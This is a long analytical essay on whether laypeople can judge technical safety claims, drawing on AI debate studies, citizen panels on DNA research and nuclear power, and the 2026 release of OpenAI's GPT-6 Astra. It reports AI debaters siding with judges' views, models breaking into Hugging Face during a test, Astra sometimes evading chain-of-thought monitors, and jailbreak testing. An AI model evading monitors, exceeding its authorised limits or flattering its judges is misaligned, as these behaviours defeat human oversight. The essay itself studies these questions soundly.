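In earlier research, people who could read the stories had answered 89 per cent of such questions correctly. The judges in the debates were also fairly good at judging how likely they were to be right. When Khan and colleagues excluded judgements made with less than 75 per cent confidence, about two-thirds of all the judgements remained, and 94 per cent of those were correct.

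Human judges did no better when they could question the debaters. Whether laypeople can ask the right questions may therefore matter less than it seems, provided that a competent rival is asking them too. When judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the correct answer had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations. Bad arguing may also explain why debate did not help judges in three earlier studies that Khan and colleagues cite, two from 2022 that used short debates between people on similar questions and one from 2023 that used AI debaters.

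Later work has been more mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other researchers have criticised the single-adviser baseline used in such experiments. An adviser who must defend a wrong answer half the time is less trustworthy than most real ones, which makes debate look better by comparison. In the strongest alternative the review describes, judges read a separate case for each answer, with no rebuttals. If that works nearly as well as a debate, people benefit mainly from hearing both sides, and less from watching experts expose each other's flaws.

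*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) moved to a subject on which people already had opinions, Covid-19. Some of the human judges who assessed claims about it doubted the scientific consensus. The judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, although the benefit was greatest for those who already accepted mainstream science. When a single adviser argued against what these judges initially believed, their accuracy fell from 65.5 to 52.6 per cent, little better than chance.

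The order of speaking can also matter. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that when AI debaters took turns instead of writing simultaneously, the second speaker had a significant advantage. The models also tended to choose the side that suited the judge's apparent views over the one that matched their own earlier answers. A human expert who wants to win over a jury may do the same.

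In the latest study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) reported that debate led people to correct their judgements but did not do the same for weaker AI models. This is encouraging for lay juries but discouraging for anyone who hopes to replace them with cheap AI models.

### How much a story resembles a reactor

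The judges in the 2024 experiment had not read the story, but they could have understood it and answered the questions if they had. A resident of Kemmerer, by contrast, would not understand the sodium reactor's safety analysis even if given all of it. Both debaters in the experiment also had the story, which settled the question, and the program could check their quotations against it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right.

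Some safety disputes are about documents, and a lay judge should handle those nearly as well. She could establish from the files that NASA had stopped counting a cracked turbine blade as a failure, or what a secret committee had really recommended about missile defence. But no file recorded whether the Soviet Union would retarget its missiles during an attack, so two experts arguing about it could only have given her the reasons for their guesses.

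A judge may also be unable to find the error in a long argument. In 2020 the AI researcher Beth Barnes described debates in which one side built a long argument for a false conclusion. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong but could not say which step had failed, so nobody could show the judge the flaw. If an argument has 100 independent steps and each seems 99 per cent certain, the chance that all of them are right is only 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰), yet the judge could examine any one step and find nothing wrong. If she distrusted all long arguments, she would also distrust sound reactor safety analyses, which are very long.

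### When persuasion beats truth

Speakers who are simply good at persuasion can also sway a lay judge. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. Champion debaters who had chosen the topics and prepared for hours moved opinions 8.3 points further on a 100-point scale than a neutral chat did. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

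The AI systems seem to have won largely through volume. They wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. An AI system made about 37 checkable claims in an average conversation. At the typical length of 14 minutes, the listener had about 23 seconds to check each one. When the researchers slowed the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the debaters did after extra coaching.

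False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up. The fraction in the formula for the lay judge was close to 1.

However, these participants differed from a judge in that nobody argued the other side, nobody verified the claims, and they were giving opinions on policy instead of looking for a correct answer. They were closer to the judges who heard a single adviser. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became less accurate as a single adviser became more persuasive, but more accurate when two opposing debaters became more persuasive, because greater skill helped the debater with the correct answer more. The two studies are therefore compatible. But the 2024 debates had a strict word limit, which removed the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues identified. They therefore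 don't show that the debater with the correct answer would win if each side could send a judge 37 claims in 15 minutes.

Most of the effect also faded after five to ten months. AI's influence on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A jury that votes on the day of the hearing would decide while the effect was strongest. Jurors might be less swayed if they went home, read a written list of the disputed claims and voted a month later, though these experiments didn't test that.

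Persuasive skill is most dangerous when one side has much more of it than the other, or when experts make claims faster than anyone can check them. A forum can deal with the flood of claims by limiting how much each side may say and accepting only claims that come with a source. Unequal skill is harder to fix, because somebody has to find and pay a capable opposing expert. If the only people who understand a system well enough to criticise it work for the company that built it, the lay judge will hear experts from only one side.

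## Citizen panels that investigate a technical decision

A citizen panel is a small group of laypeople who hear evidence, question experts and report a judgement. Unlike the lay judges in the debate experiments, its members can request more documents and call new witnesses, and they may have months to do so. Dahl's minipopulus was a design for such panels. If premise 3 of the evaluation argument is true, the extra time should make little difference, because the members still won't be able to tell a sound technical answer from a poor one.

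### Why Cambridge intervened in genetic research

Recombinant DNA research joins DNA from different species, often by putting a foreign gene into bacteria. In 1974 leading biologists voluntarily postponed some of these experiments because they feared creating dangerous organisms. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds much American medical research, issued guidelines for resuming them. The guidelines ranked experiments by risk and required both physical and biological containment. Physical containment ranged from P1 laboratories, the least restrictive, to P4, the most restrictive. Biological containment relied on bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In a strain certified as EK2, no more than one cell in 100 million should be able to pass on the foreign DNA outside special laboratory conditions.

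Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its biologists objected. The city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a local weekly. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that he enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for parking. But he also asked why anyone would do such work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. Biologists had treated the risk as a matter for laboratories and their funders, whereas Vellucci considered it a matter of public health, over which Massachusetts cities had broad powers.

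After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments and for a review board, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The group, made up of left-wing scientists, had criticised the research.

James Sullivan, the city manager, explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a board of advocates and neutral citizens because the advocates would spend their time trying to sway the others. He also rejected a board of biologists because they were the ones in dispute and few lacked a firm opinion. The planners of the science court, who faced the same difficulty that summer, preferred scientists from neighbouring fields.

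Sullivan instead appointed residents to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. They included a businessman who had been mayor, a former councillor, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a member of a neighbourhood committee, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and an infectious disease specialist. Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist sympathetic to Science for the People, also served. Accounts differ on whether the board had eight or nine members. None was a molecular biologist, but with a specialist in infectious diseases among them, they knew more about bacteria than most groups of residents would.

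Sullivan asked the board to examine how the containment worked, how anyone would check that laboratories followed the rules, and what would happen in an accident such as a fire. The board could ask for laboratory plans and for reports from the universities' own safety committees, and could hire consultants if Sullivan approved. It heard about 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, while the council extended the moratorium. Its members saw themselves as a citizens' court and wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt that the research was safe for the city. They left aside philosophical questions about genetic engineering.

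### The safeguards the board added

The members unanimously recommended letting P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. Vellucci tried to ban the research altogether. When that failed, he joined the other eight councillors in adopting the board's proposals, as reported by Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) told institutions to:

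- write a safety manual and train all laboratory staff
- put technicians and at least one outside resident on their safety committees
- use bacteria of at least EK2 standard in every P3 experiment
- check that the bacterial strain was pure, and test the resulting organisms for resistance to common antibiotics
- try to detect whether the bacteria had survived in workers' intestines
- investigate unusual illnesses among workers and report them to the city's health commissioner.

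The ordinance banned any experiment that needed stricter containment than P3 with EK2. It also created a permanent Cambridge Biohazards Committee to review proposals and visit laboratories. Anyone who broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

Daniel Hayes, the former mayor who chaired the board, said the members had taken these safeguards from other groups' reports, and that the EK2 rule came from a study at the University of Michigan. Scientists on both sides respected the result. George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, praised the board to Dalton in *DNA, Eventually*.

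Meselson's one reservation was that the EK2 rule made P3 laboratories safe enough for P4 experiments. Hayes replied that the NIH might later move some experiments from P4 to P3, and that the extra precaution would cause researchers little trouble. He did not need to know biology to see that an agency might relax its own rules. His second point was weaker, since David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning virologist at MIT, soon complained that the ordinance forbade work the NIH allowed. The city's new health commissioner was unsympathetic and suggested that if safe enough organisms did not exist, scientists now had a reason to create them.

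### What the members judged and what they took on trust

The board's own contribution was mostly to judge the arrangements around the science. Its members asked who would notice an escape, who would tell the city, and whether the technicians who handled the bacteria had any say. A layperson can also easily understand why the purity check matters, since requiring a weak strain is pointless if a hardier one has contaminated the flask.

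The panel members largely took the biology on trust. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so even if only one in 100 million could pass on the foreign DNA, there would be 10,000 such cells. Whether 10,000 cells matter depends on which gene they carry and how closely a sewer resembles the conditions in which scientists tested the strain. The members could ask a microbiologist both questions, but they could not check the answers. They also relied on the NIH to rank the experiments by danger. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022), a later version of the ordinance, still requires "strict conformity" with the NIH's guidelines.

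According to Cambridge Day, about 130 biotechnology companies now hold city permits, and nobody has linked the research to a public health crisis. That could be because the board prevented accidents or because the research was harmless all along. The historian Christoffer Leber argues in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (2025) that journalists, activists and scholars turned the Cambridge episode into a model of public participation, and that the events were less revolutionary than this suggests. Krimsky, who wrote one of the main histories of the controversy, had sat on the board. Wald and Meselson's praise is harder to discount, because they disagreed about the research itself.

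### Who answered to the city afterwards

A board that disbands after reporting cannot hold anyone accountable for what happens next. The ordinance gave that job to the Biohazards Committee, but in spring 1979 its chair warned that it had lost too many members to enforce the rules. The council had also accidentally repealed the rules in 1978, and the mistake went unnoticed until 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen asked about opening a laboratory.

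The city revived the committee and called back the review board. The new inquiry found that wooden sewer pipes more than 100 years old served many buildings near Biogen's site and often leaked into basements. Nobody could say whether the laboratory would drain into them. Biogen promised to sterilise its waste before it left the building. Residents did not need to know molecular biology to ask about drains, which had received little attention in the national debate. Studying the evidence had not reassured everyone. One former board member told a hearing that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened".

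The council passed a revised ordinance in 1981 that set a separate process for large-scale work and required annual inspections. On 4 June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of genetically engineered bacteria down a sink. The company's president had to answer pointed questions from city officials while Biogen was seeking their approval for a larger plant. By then Cambridge had accountability in Bovens's sense, but it came more than five years after the board's report and depended on Biogen still needing the city's approval.

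### South Korea's panel on two reactors

In 2017 South Korea gave a much larger panel a more direct choice, whether to finish or cancel two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned on cancelling them. By the time he took office, builders had completed more than a quarter of the work and spent about 1.6 trillion won, or roughly $1.4 billion. His government paused construction for three months and promised to respect the panel's conclusion.

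A committee led by a retired Supreme Court judge ran the process. Pollsters telephoned about 20,000 people, and the committee drew 500 at random from the nearly 6,000 willing to take part, so that the group matched the population in age, sex and opinion on the reactors. Participedia, an online collection of cases of public participation, reports that 478 attended the orientation and 471 voted.

The members first received a 70-page sourcebook. The committee wrote the chapters on the procedure and on nuclear power, and each side wrote a chapter making its case. Half of the copies printed the two sides' chapters in reverse order, so that neither gained from coming first. The committee also asked nuclear energy experts to check the material. After studying it and watching online lectures, the members met for three days in October to hear both sides, discuss the arguments in small groups and question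 experts. The committee polled them along the way:

| When | Finish the reactors | Cancel them | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First telephone poll | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Start of the three-day meeting | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| End of the meeting | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |
| End of the meeting, with no "undecided" option | 59.5% | 40.5% | n/a |

Both sides gained support. This could have happened without anyone changing sides, if nearly two-thirds of the undecided members who made up their minds chose to finish the reactors. But some members may have switched in opposite directions, which the totals would not show. The members also became better informed, answering about six of eight factual questions correctly in the final poll, up from about three at the orientation.

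The quiz shows that the panel members absorbed information, but not that they could tell a good safety argument from a bad one. Someone can learn how many reactors a country has and still be unable to judge an earthquake analysis. The vote doesn't show that they could either, because there is no agreed right answer to compare it with. A member might have voted to finish the reactors because she accepted the engineers' case, or because she didn't want to waste 1.6 trillion won.

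Moon's cabinet resumed construction within days. Asked separately, 53 per cent of the panel's members had said that the country should rely less on nuclear power, and the government also confirmed its plan to phase out nuclear power. Moon's successor abandoned that plan in 2022. The panel strongly influenced the decision on construction, but it held no expert to account. It did not ask the reactors' designers or the safety regulator to defend their past conduct, and neither faced consequences for a poor answer.

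Critics objected to both the panel's answer and the question it was asked. The Dissolve's *Nuclear Twins Born Out of a Wrong Question*, a Korean commentary, argues that Moon was also using the panel to end the controversy, although deliberation does not guarantee a good result and a minority may turn out to be right. Asking only about two half-built reactors made the money already spent seem more important than it would have seemed in a general debate about energy. Opponents of the reactors also complained that the builders' side could draw on experts from state-funded institutes, and that a national sample included very few people who lived nearby.

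Random selection doesn't resolve these complaints. Chance in selecting the 471 members could have shifted the result by about 4.4 percentage points either way, so another panel would probably have reached the same verdict from the same material, but might have reached a different one from a different sourcebook.

### Weighing expert testimony about nuclear waste

A citizens' jury in South Australia came closer to evaluating technical reasons. In 2016 a royal commission recommended that the state pursue a plan to store other countries' spent nuclear fuel. The commission expected the plan to bring in over A$100 billion more than it cost. The government convened more than 300 citizens, who met for six days over three weekends. Two-thirds of them did not want the state to pursue the plan under any circumstances.

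The jurors gave several reasons, including the lack of consent from Aboriginal people and their own distrust of the government's ability to run the project. They also wrote that the commission's economic findings rested on unsubstantiated assumptions. The forecast depended on what other countries would pay, but spent fuel had no established market price. Like Tizard, the jurors questioned an assumption instead of the arithmetic, and they could do so without modeling the project. They were less able to judge whether rock would contain the waste for thousands of years.

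The jurors' distrust of the government may also have made them more inclined to find faults in the forecast. A jury that wanted the money might have accepted the same assumptions. The premier, Jay Weatherill, first suggested a referendum, but dropped the plan the next year after the opposition opposed it.

People outside a panel have to decide how much weight to give its conclusions. *Technical issues and engagement processes* reports an American survey on who should choose sites for nuclear waste. Respondents who had served on a trial jury were more likely to support letting a citizen panel choose, which suggests that seeing laypeople weigh evidence builds some confidence in them. But when respondents decided whether to support a panel's choice of site, their views on nuclear power seemed to matter more than their views on the procedure. Participants in Kahan's experiment judged climate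 experts similarly.

### What companies have asked the public about AI

The leading AI developers have also consulted the public, mostly about how their systems should behave. In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. The same year, Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should treat their users. OpenAI paid ten teams to test ways of collecting public views. In 2025, it surveyed about 1,000 people around the world, then changed parts of the document that describes how its models should behave.

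Governments have convened panels too. Belgium selected 60 residents by lot in 2024, and they spent three weekends preparing recommendations on AI for the country's leaders.

Participants in these exercises said what they valued, which laypeople can do even if the evaluation argument is correct. None of the exercises asked them to judge a developer's claim that a particular model was safe, so the exercises provide almost no evidence about premise 3. A chatbot that follows popular principles in ordinary conversation may still help someone build a weapon, and people answering a survey about principles have no reason to look at the test results.

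### How much power the panels had

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for how much power an organisation has given up to a public process. They call it the Democracy Levels framework:

- **Level 0:** the organisation decides alone.
- **Level 1:** it consults the public when it likes, on a question it chooses, and interprets the answer as it wishes.
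- **Level 2:** the public process produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the organisation vetoes or amends it by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance.
- **Level 3:** the decision is binding as long as it is feasible.
- **Level 4:** a binding process starts automatically when a stated condition is met, such as a plan to release a new model.
- **Level 5:** the public process also controls when and how such decisions happen.

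By these definitions, most of the panels had little formal power.

| Panel | What it considered | Level | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, 1976–77 | Whether P3 research was safe enough for the city | 1 | The council enacted its proposals |
| South Australia, 2016 | Whether to store foreign nuclear waste | 1 | The premier later dropped the plan |
| South Korea, 2017 | Whether to finish two reactors | Between 1 and 2 | The government resumed construction |
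| Anthropic, 2023 | Which principles a chatbot should follow | 1 | Anthropic trained a research model on them and used one in a released model |
| Meta, 2023 | How chatbots should treat users | 1 | Meta remained free to use or ignore the results |

South Korea's panel ranks higher because the government had publicly promised to respect its answer, though no law obliged it to. The Cambridge board had only Level 1 power but wrote proposals detailed enough for the council to copy into law. Ovadya and colleagues grade a process's quality separately, on criteria such as whether its members are representative, well informed and hard to manipulate. They warn against making a poor process binding. The Cambridge board would score badly on representativeness because one official picked its members.

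The framework measures who makes a decision, not whether anyone has to answer for it. A Level 3 panel could order a company to delay a model without hearing from the engineers who tested it. The Cambridge board had no power to give orders, but it persuaded the council to create a committee that could demand reports and a commissioner who could close a laboratory. If an AI company invited a panel to examine its safety tests, the panel might find a serious flaw and publish it. Unless somebody could then delay the release, cut off funding or remove the people responsible, the company would have provided information without being held accountable.

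### Whether other citizens should trust a panel

Almost everyone affected by a panel's decision won't have heard the evidence. In 2015 the political theorists Mark Warren and John Gastil argued that these people can still reasonably rely on the panel's conclusion. Citizens can't study every issue, so they already depend on parties, campaign groups and commentators, who often gain from misleading them. The members of a well-run panel resemble the public, aren't running for election, and have had time to learn about the issue. They therefore meet Lupia and McCubbins's conditions for believing a speaker.

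Oregon has used citizen panels to review ballot measures. In 2014 a panel of 20 randomly chosen voters spent three and a half days on a measure, then wrote a page of findings and arguments for each side. The state printed the page in the pamphlet it sends to every household with a registered voter. In an experiment on an earlier panel, support for the measure that panel had reviewed fell substantially among voters who read its statement.

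Cristina Lafont, another political theorist, thinks such deference is a mistake. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that a panel stops resembling the public once its members have learned things the public has not. Panel members also disagree with each other, so a Korean who read that 59.5 per cent of them wanted to finish the reactors could not tell whether she would have joined that majority or the 40.5 per cent who did not. If she follows the majority anyway, she defers blindly to strangers who may not share her values, and in Lafont's view she gives up her own part in the decision.

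Better reporting would answer part of this objection. Suppose 60 percent of a panel votes for a reactor, but 70 percent of the members who began with strong fears about accidents vote against it. A voter with the same fears learns much more from the second figure than from the first. Warren and Gastil can also reply that she needn't defer completely, since she can treat the vote as one piece of evidence. But the breakdown helps her only if the members heard a fair selection of experts, and she will usually have to take that on trust as well.

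Lafont would keep panels, but use them to challenge officials and start public arguments rather than to settle those arguments. This requires less trust in a panel, because other people can take up its question without accepting its verdict. For example, anyone in East Cambridge could have asked Biogen which sewer it was going to use.

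## Who decides that a frontier AI model is safe enough

TerraPower needed a permit from the NRC to build its reactor, but OpenAI needed no such permit to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, even though it had announced two days earlier that the model had reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. Frontier AI models such as Astra are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

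The developer of a frontier model does most of the work that the applicant, the staff and the commissioners shared in the Kemmerer case. It writes a safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that sets out which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. It then chooses tests, interprets the results, and decides which safeguards the model needs and whether to release it. Finally, it publishes a system card describing the tests and the safeguards.

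The evaluation argument is about whether a forum is competent to judge such decisions, but it isn't obvious that there was a forum for Astra at all. No American regulator had to approve the release, though a congressional committee could question OpenAI's executives afterwards and customers could stop paying.

### From warning to release in 27 days

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached "Critical", the level above "High" in its framework. It published this warning the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training. During a test in July, other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.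 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both events as reasons for stronger safeguards during development.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating. The company said it would at first restrict advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. It would not say exactly when the general version was coming, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI released both the model and its system card.

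A legislator without technical training could check this sequence of events. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a warning while it was still unsure and for announcing the rating before the release. But the public heard that the safeguards were adequate two days before it could read the full evidence, and by the time anyone could find a fault in the system card, OpenAI had already carried out its decision.

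### What counts as dangerous

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

A legislator can understand this definition and ask how many systems count as "many". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system without giving it technical advice. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts later found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the official version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official version. It gained control of the operating system within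 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It found serious flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Anyone who reads the definition and Irregular's result can see that they may not match. OpenAI chose the more serious rating, which obliged it to add safeguards, so a legislator has little reason to suspect it of stretching the definition to release the model sooner. But to judge whether the rating was right, she would need to know what Irregular meant by "fully hardened" and whether OpenAI's browser met that standard.

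### Choosing tests and interpreting them

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI warned that Astra might have learned about these flaws in training, which would inflate the score. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it also used two previously unknown flaws.

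A senator can understand that a student who has seen the exam questions may get an undeserved top mark. She would have to trust OpenAI that the second test didn't have this problem, but outsiders can confirm some claims about what a model can do. In November OpenAI released another model rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that researchers used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classed them as high-severity and began releasing fixes. A senator could ask Mozilla to confirm this. She couldn't check a claim that a model will not help criminals in the same way, because nobody can point to attacks that did not happen.

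How a developer scores the answers can also determine whether a model passes. One of Astra's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to create a biological threat, and OpenAI treats 80 per cent as a sign of High capability. Astra got 38 right, or 63 per cent. It also refused or avoided many questions, and OpenAI counted those responses as correct, which raised the score to 54, or 90 per cent. This was a cautious choice, because someone who got around the refusals might obtain the answers. A less cautious company could have reported 63 per cent and said the model was below the threshold.

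### Where to draw the line

OpenAI used four other tests to decide whether Astra had reached the Critical level in biology, meaning it could help an expert create a new kind of threat. Where OpenAI also tested a version trained not to refuse, the table gives the better of the two results.

| What the model had to predict | Mark for Critical | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells package their contents | 0.60 | 0.528 |
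| How single changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter cells through different mammals' proteins | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus and bacterial DNA evolve together | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

Astra fell short of all four thresholds, so OpenAI did not rate it Critical in biology. A legislator can check that Astra's score of 0.528 on the first test is below the threshold of 0.60, but not whether 0.60 was the right threshold. Astra would have passed that test if OpenAI had chosen 0.50. The company said that setting thresholds for the other three tests was "difficult" and that it had relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It expects to change the thresholds as it learns more.

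The experts can say what a model that scores 0.60 could probably do in a laboratory. But choosing the threshold also involves inductive risk, since a lower threshold would slow down more legitimate research and a higher one would expose more people to a dangerous model.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, rates the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer or users did not intend, as "low". This rating covers more than OpenAI's Critical label because it depends on what the model will do as well as what it can do. Calling the risk low also involves a value judgement that is easy to miss, so a legislator could ask Anthropic how likely and how severe a harm could be before it would no longer call the risk low. She would need specialists to judge whether the risk from Opus 5.5 was below that level.

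### Whether the safeguards are good enough

After OpenAI decided that Astra was dangerous, it had to decide whether the safeguards made the model safe enough to release. It tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the cyberattack prompts, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor.

That is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The real figure could be much lower, because the test didn't include the other filters that OpenAI uses when the public has access to the model. A legislator can do this arithmetic but can't tell how many attacks those filters would stop.

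Four private companies also looked for jailbreaks, and none found one serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra refused only 82.9 per cent of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, whereas OpenAI's own test had found that it responded safely to 99.8 per cent of the most severe biology requests. The two tests used different questions and scoring methods, so both figures may be correct. A senator could notice the gap and ask which test is closer to what a terrorist would type, but she would need a biologist's help to judge the answer.

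The restricted features are easier for a layperson to examine. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks that involved writing a demonstration attack. For approved customers of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for security specialists, it completed 92 per cent. Much of the protection therefore depends on whom OpenAI approves. Legislators already write rules about how banks check their customers' identities, and they could ask how OpenAI checks its customers without knowing how an exploit works. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company also offered GPT-6 Cyber first to a small number of approved customers.

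OpenAI published only a summary of the report behind its final decision. The full version went to its internal Safety Advisory Group, which made a recommendation, and to the company's leaders, who decided the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI said some details could help attackers, but this risk doesn't justify withholding them from an inspector with security clearance.

In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also disclosed a serious weakness in how it monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. This monitoring worked less well on Astra than on its predecessor. Astra was less likely to write incriminating things in its chain of thought, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI added that Astra was also less likely to break safety rules. A legislator could reasonably give the company credit for publishing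 a finding that made its product look worse. But to judge whether the lower chance of misbehaviour makes up for the lower chance of catching it, she would have to rely on OpenAI's estimates of both.

The system card has also changed since the release. On 9 September OpenAI added that a model with no observed failures is not necessarily reliable in every setting. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the test wrongly. OpenAI listed these changes at the top of the card, as a responsible expert should, but a legislator who read the first version would have found the caveat about reliability less prominent.

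### When the developer changes the rules

Holding an AI developer accountable requires a standard to judge it by, and developers write their own standards. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

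Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if a careful company stops while less careful ones continue, the most dangerous systems will still arrive, and the careful company will have less influence over them. The argument is plausible, but a rival developer could use it too, and then nobody would stop. The newsletter Transformer headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". The new policy removes the promise to pause when a rival is close behind. Critics can fairly object that this is when the promise matters most, because it is when a company most wants to break it.

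Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was also revising its standard, the Preparedness Framework, after Astra had come close to the critical threshold. The company's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs. A company that can change the rules after seeing the results can always comply with them, even if it has good reasons for the change. OpenAI does have good reasons, because it first published the framework in 2023, well before its models had abilities like Astra's.

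A layperson can compare the old text with the new one, as an outsider could have compared NASA's successive rules on cracked turbine blades. She can ask whether the change makes release easier, whether the company made it before or after a model approached the old limit, and who outside the company agreed to it. She doesn't need a specialist to see that OpenAI's tougher safeguards during development and Anthropic's dropped promise differ on the first question.

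Some of the facts that outsiders had to take on trust were not technical. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for its framework. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained. An official with the power to demand staff records could quickly settle the dispute.

Published standards can also describe behavior that a company's models have not yet achieved. On 29 October OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that the company had admitted its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. Readers can learn from the document how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but they would need test results to know how closely the models follow it.

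Developers sometimes make safety decisions against their own commercial interests. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI also paused training of its most powerful models that month after a series of incidents. It resumed in October with stronger protections and without giving the models internet access, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. These decisions cost the company money, which makes its concern about safety more believable. But OpenAI applied its own standards and could have decided otherwise without consulting anyone.

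### Whether AI differs from earlier technologies

Premise 2 of the evaluation argument applied to reactors and missiles long before it applied to AI. Rost, who compared six arrangements for governing AI, argues that frontier AI makes the problem different in kind. At one end of his scale is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend again. Its maker keeps the method secret, but any statistician could assess it if the maker published it. At the other end, he argues, the system under review may manipulate its own evaluation or become part of the process that oversees it. Disclosure then no longer helps, because the overseer can read everything and still be unable to evaluate the system. Unlike a pump, which works much the same way on a test bench as in a power plant, a frontier model may behave differently under test.

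Astra gives his claim some support. OpenAI already used AI in overseeing the model, with AI systems attacking it, grading some of its answers and watching what it did. Publishing every chain of thought would also be less useful if the model left out what the monitors were looking for.

But much of what a legislator could not check about Astra was information that OpenAI had withheld: the full safeguards report, the names of the products Astra broke into and the details of its attacks. A specialist allowed to read it could have judged the company's decision better, just as a statistician could judge COMPAS. Disclosure may not be enough for frontier AI, but more disclosure by developers would still help.

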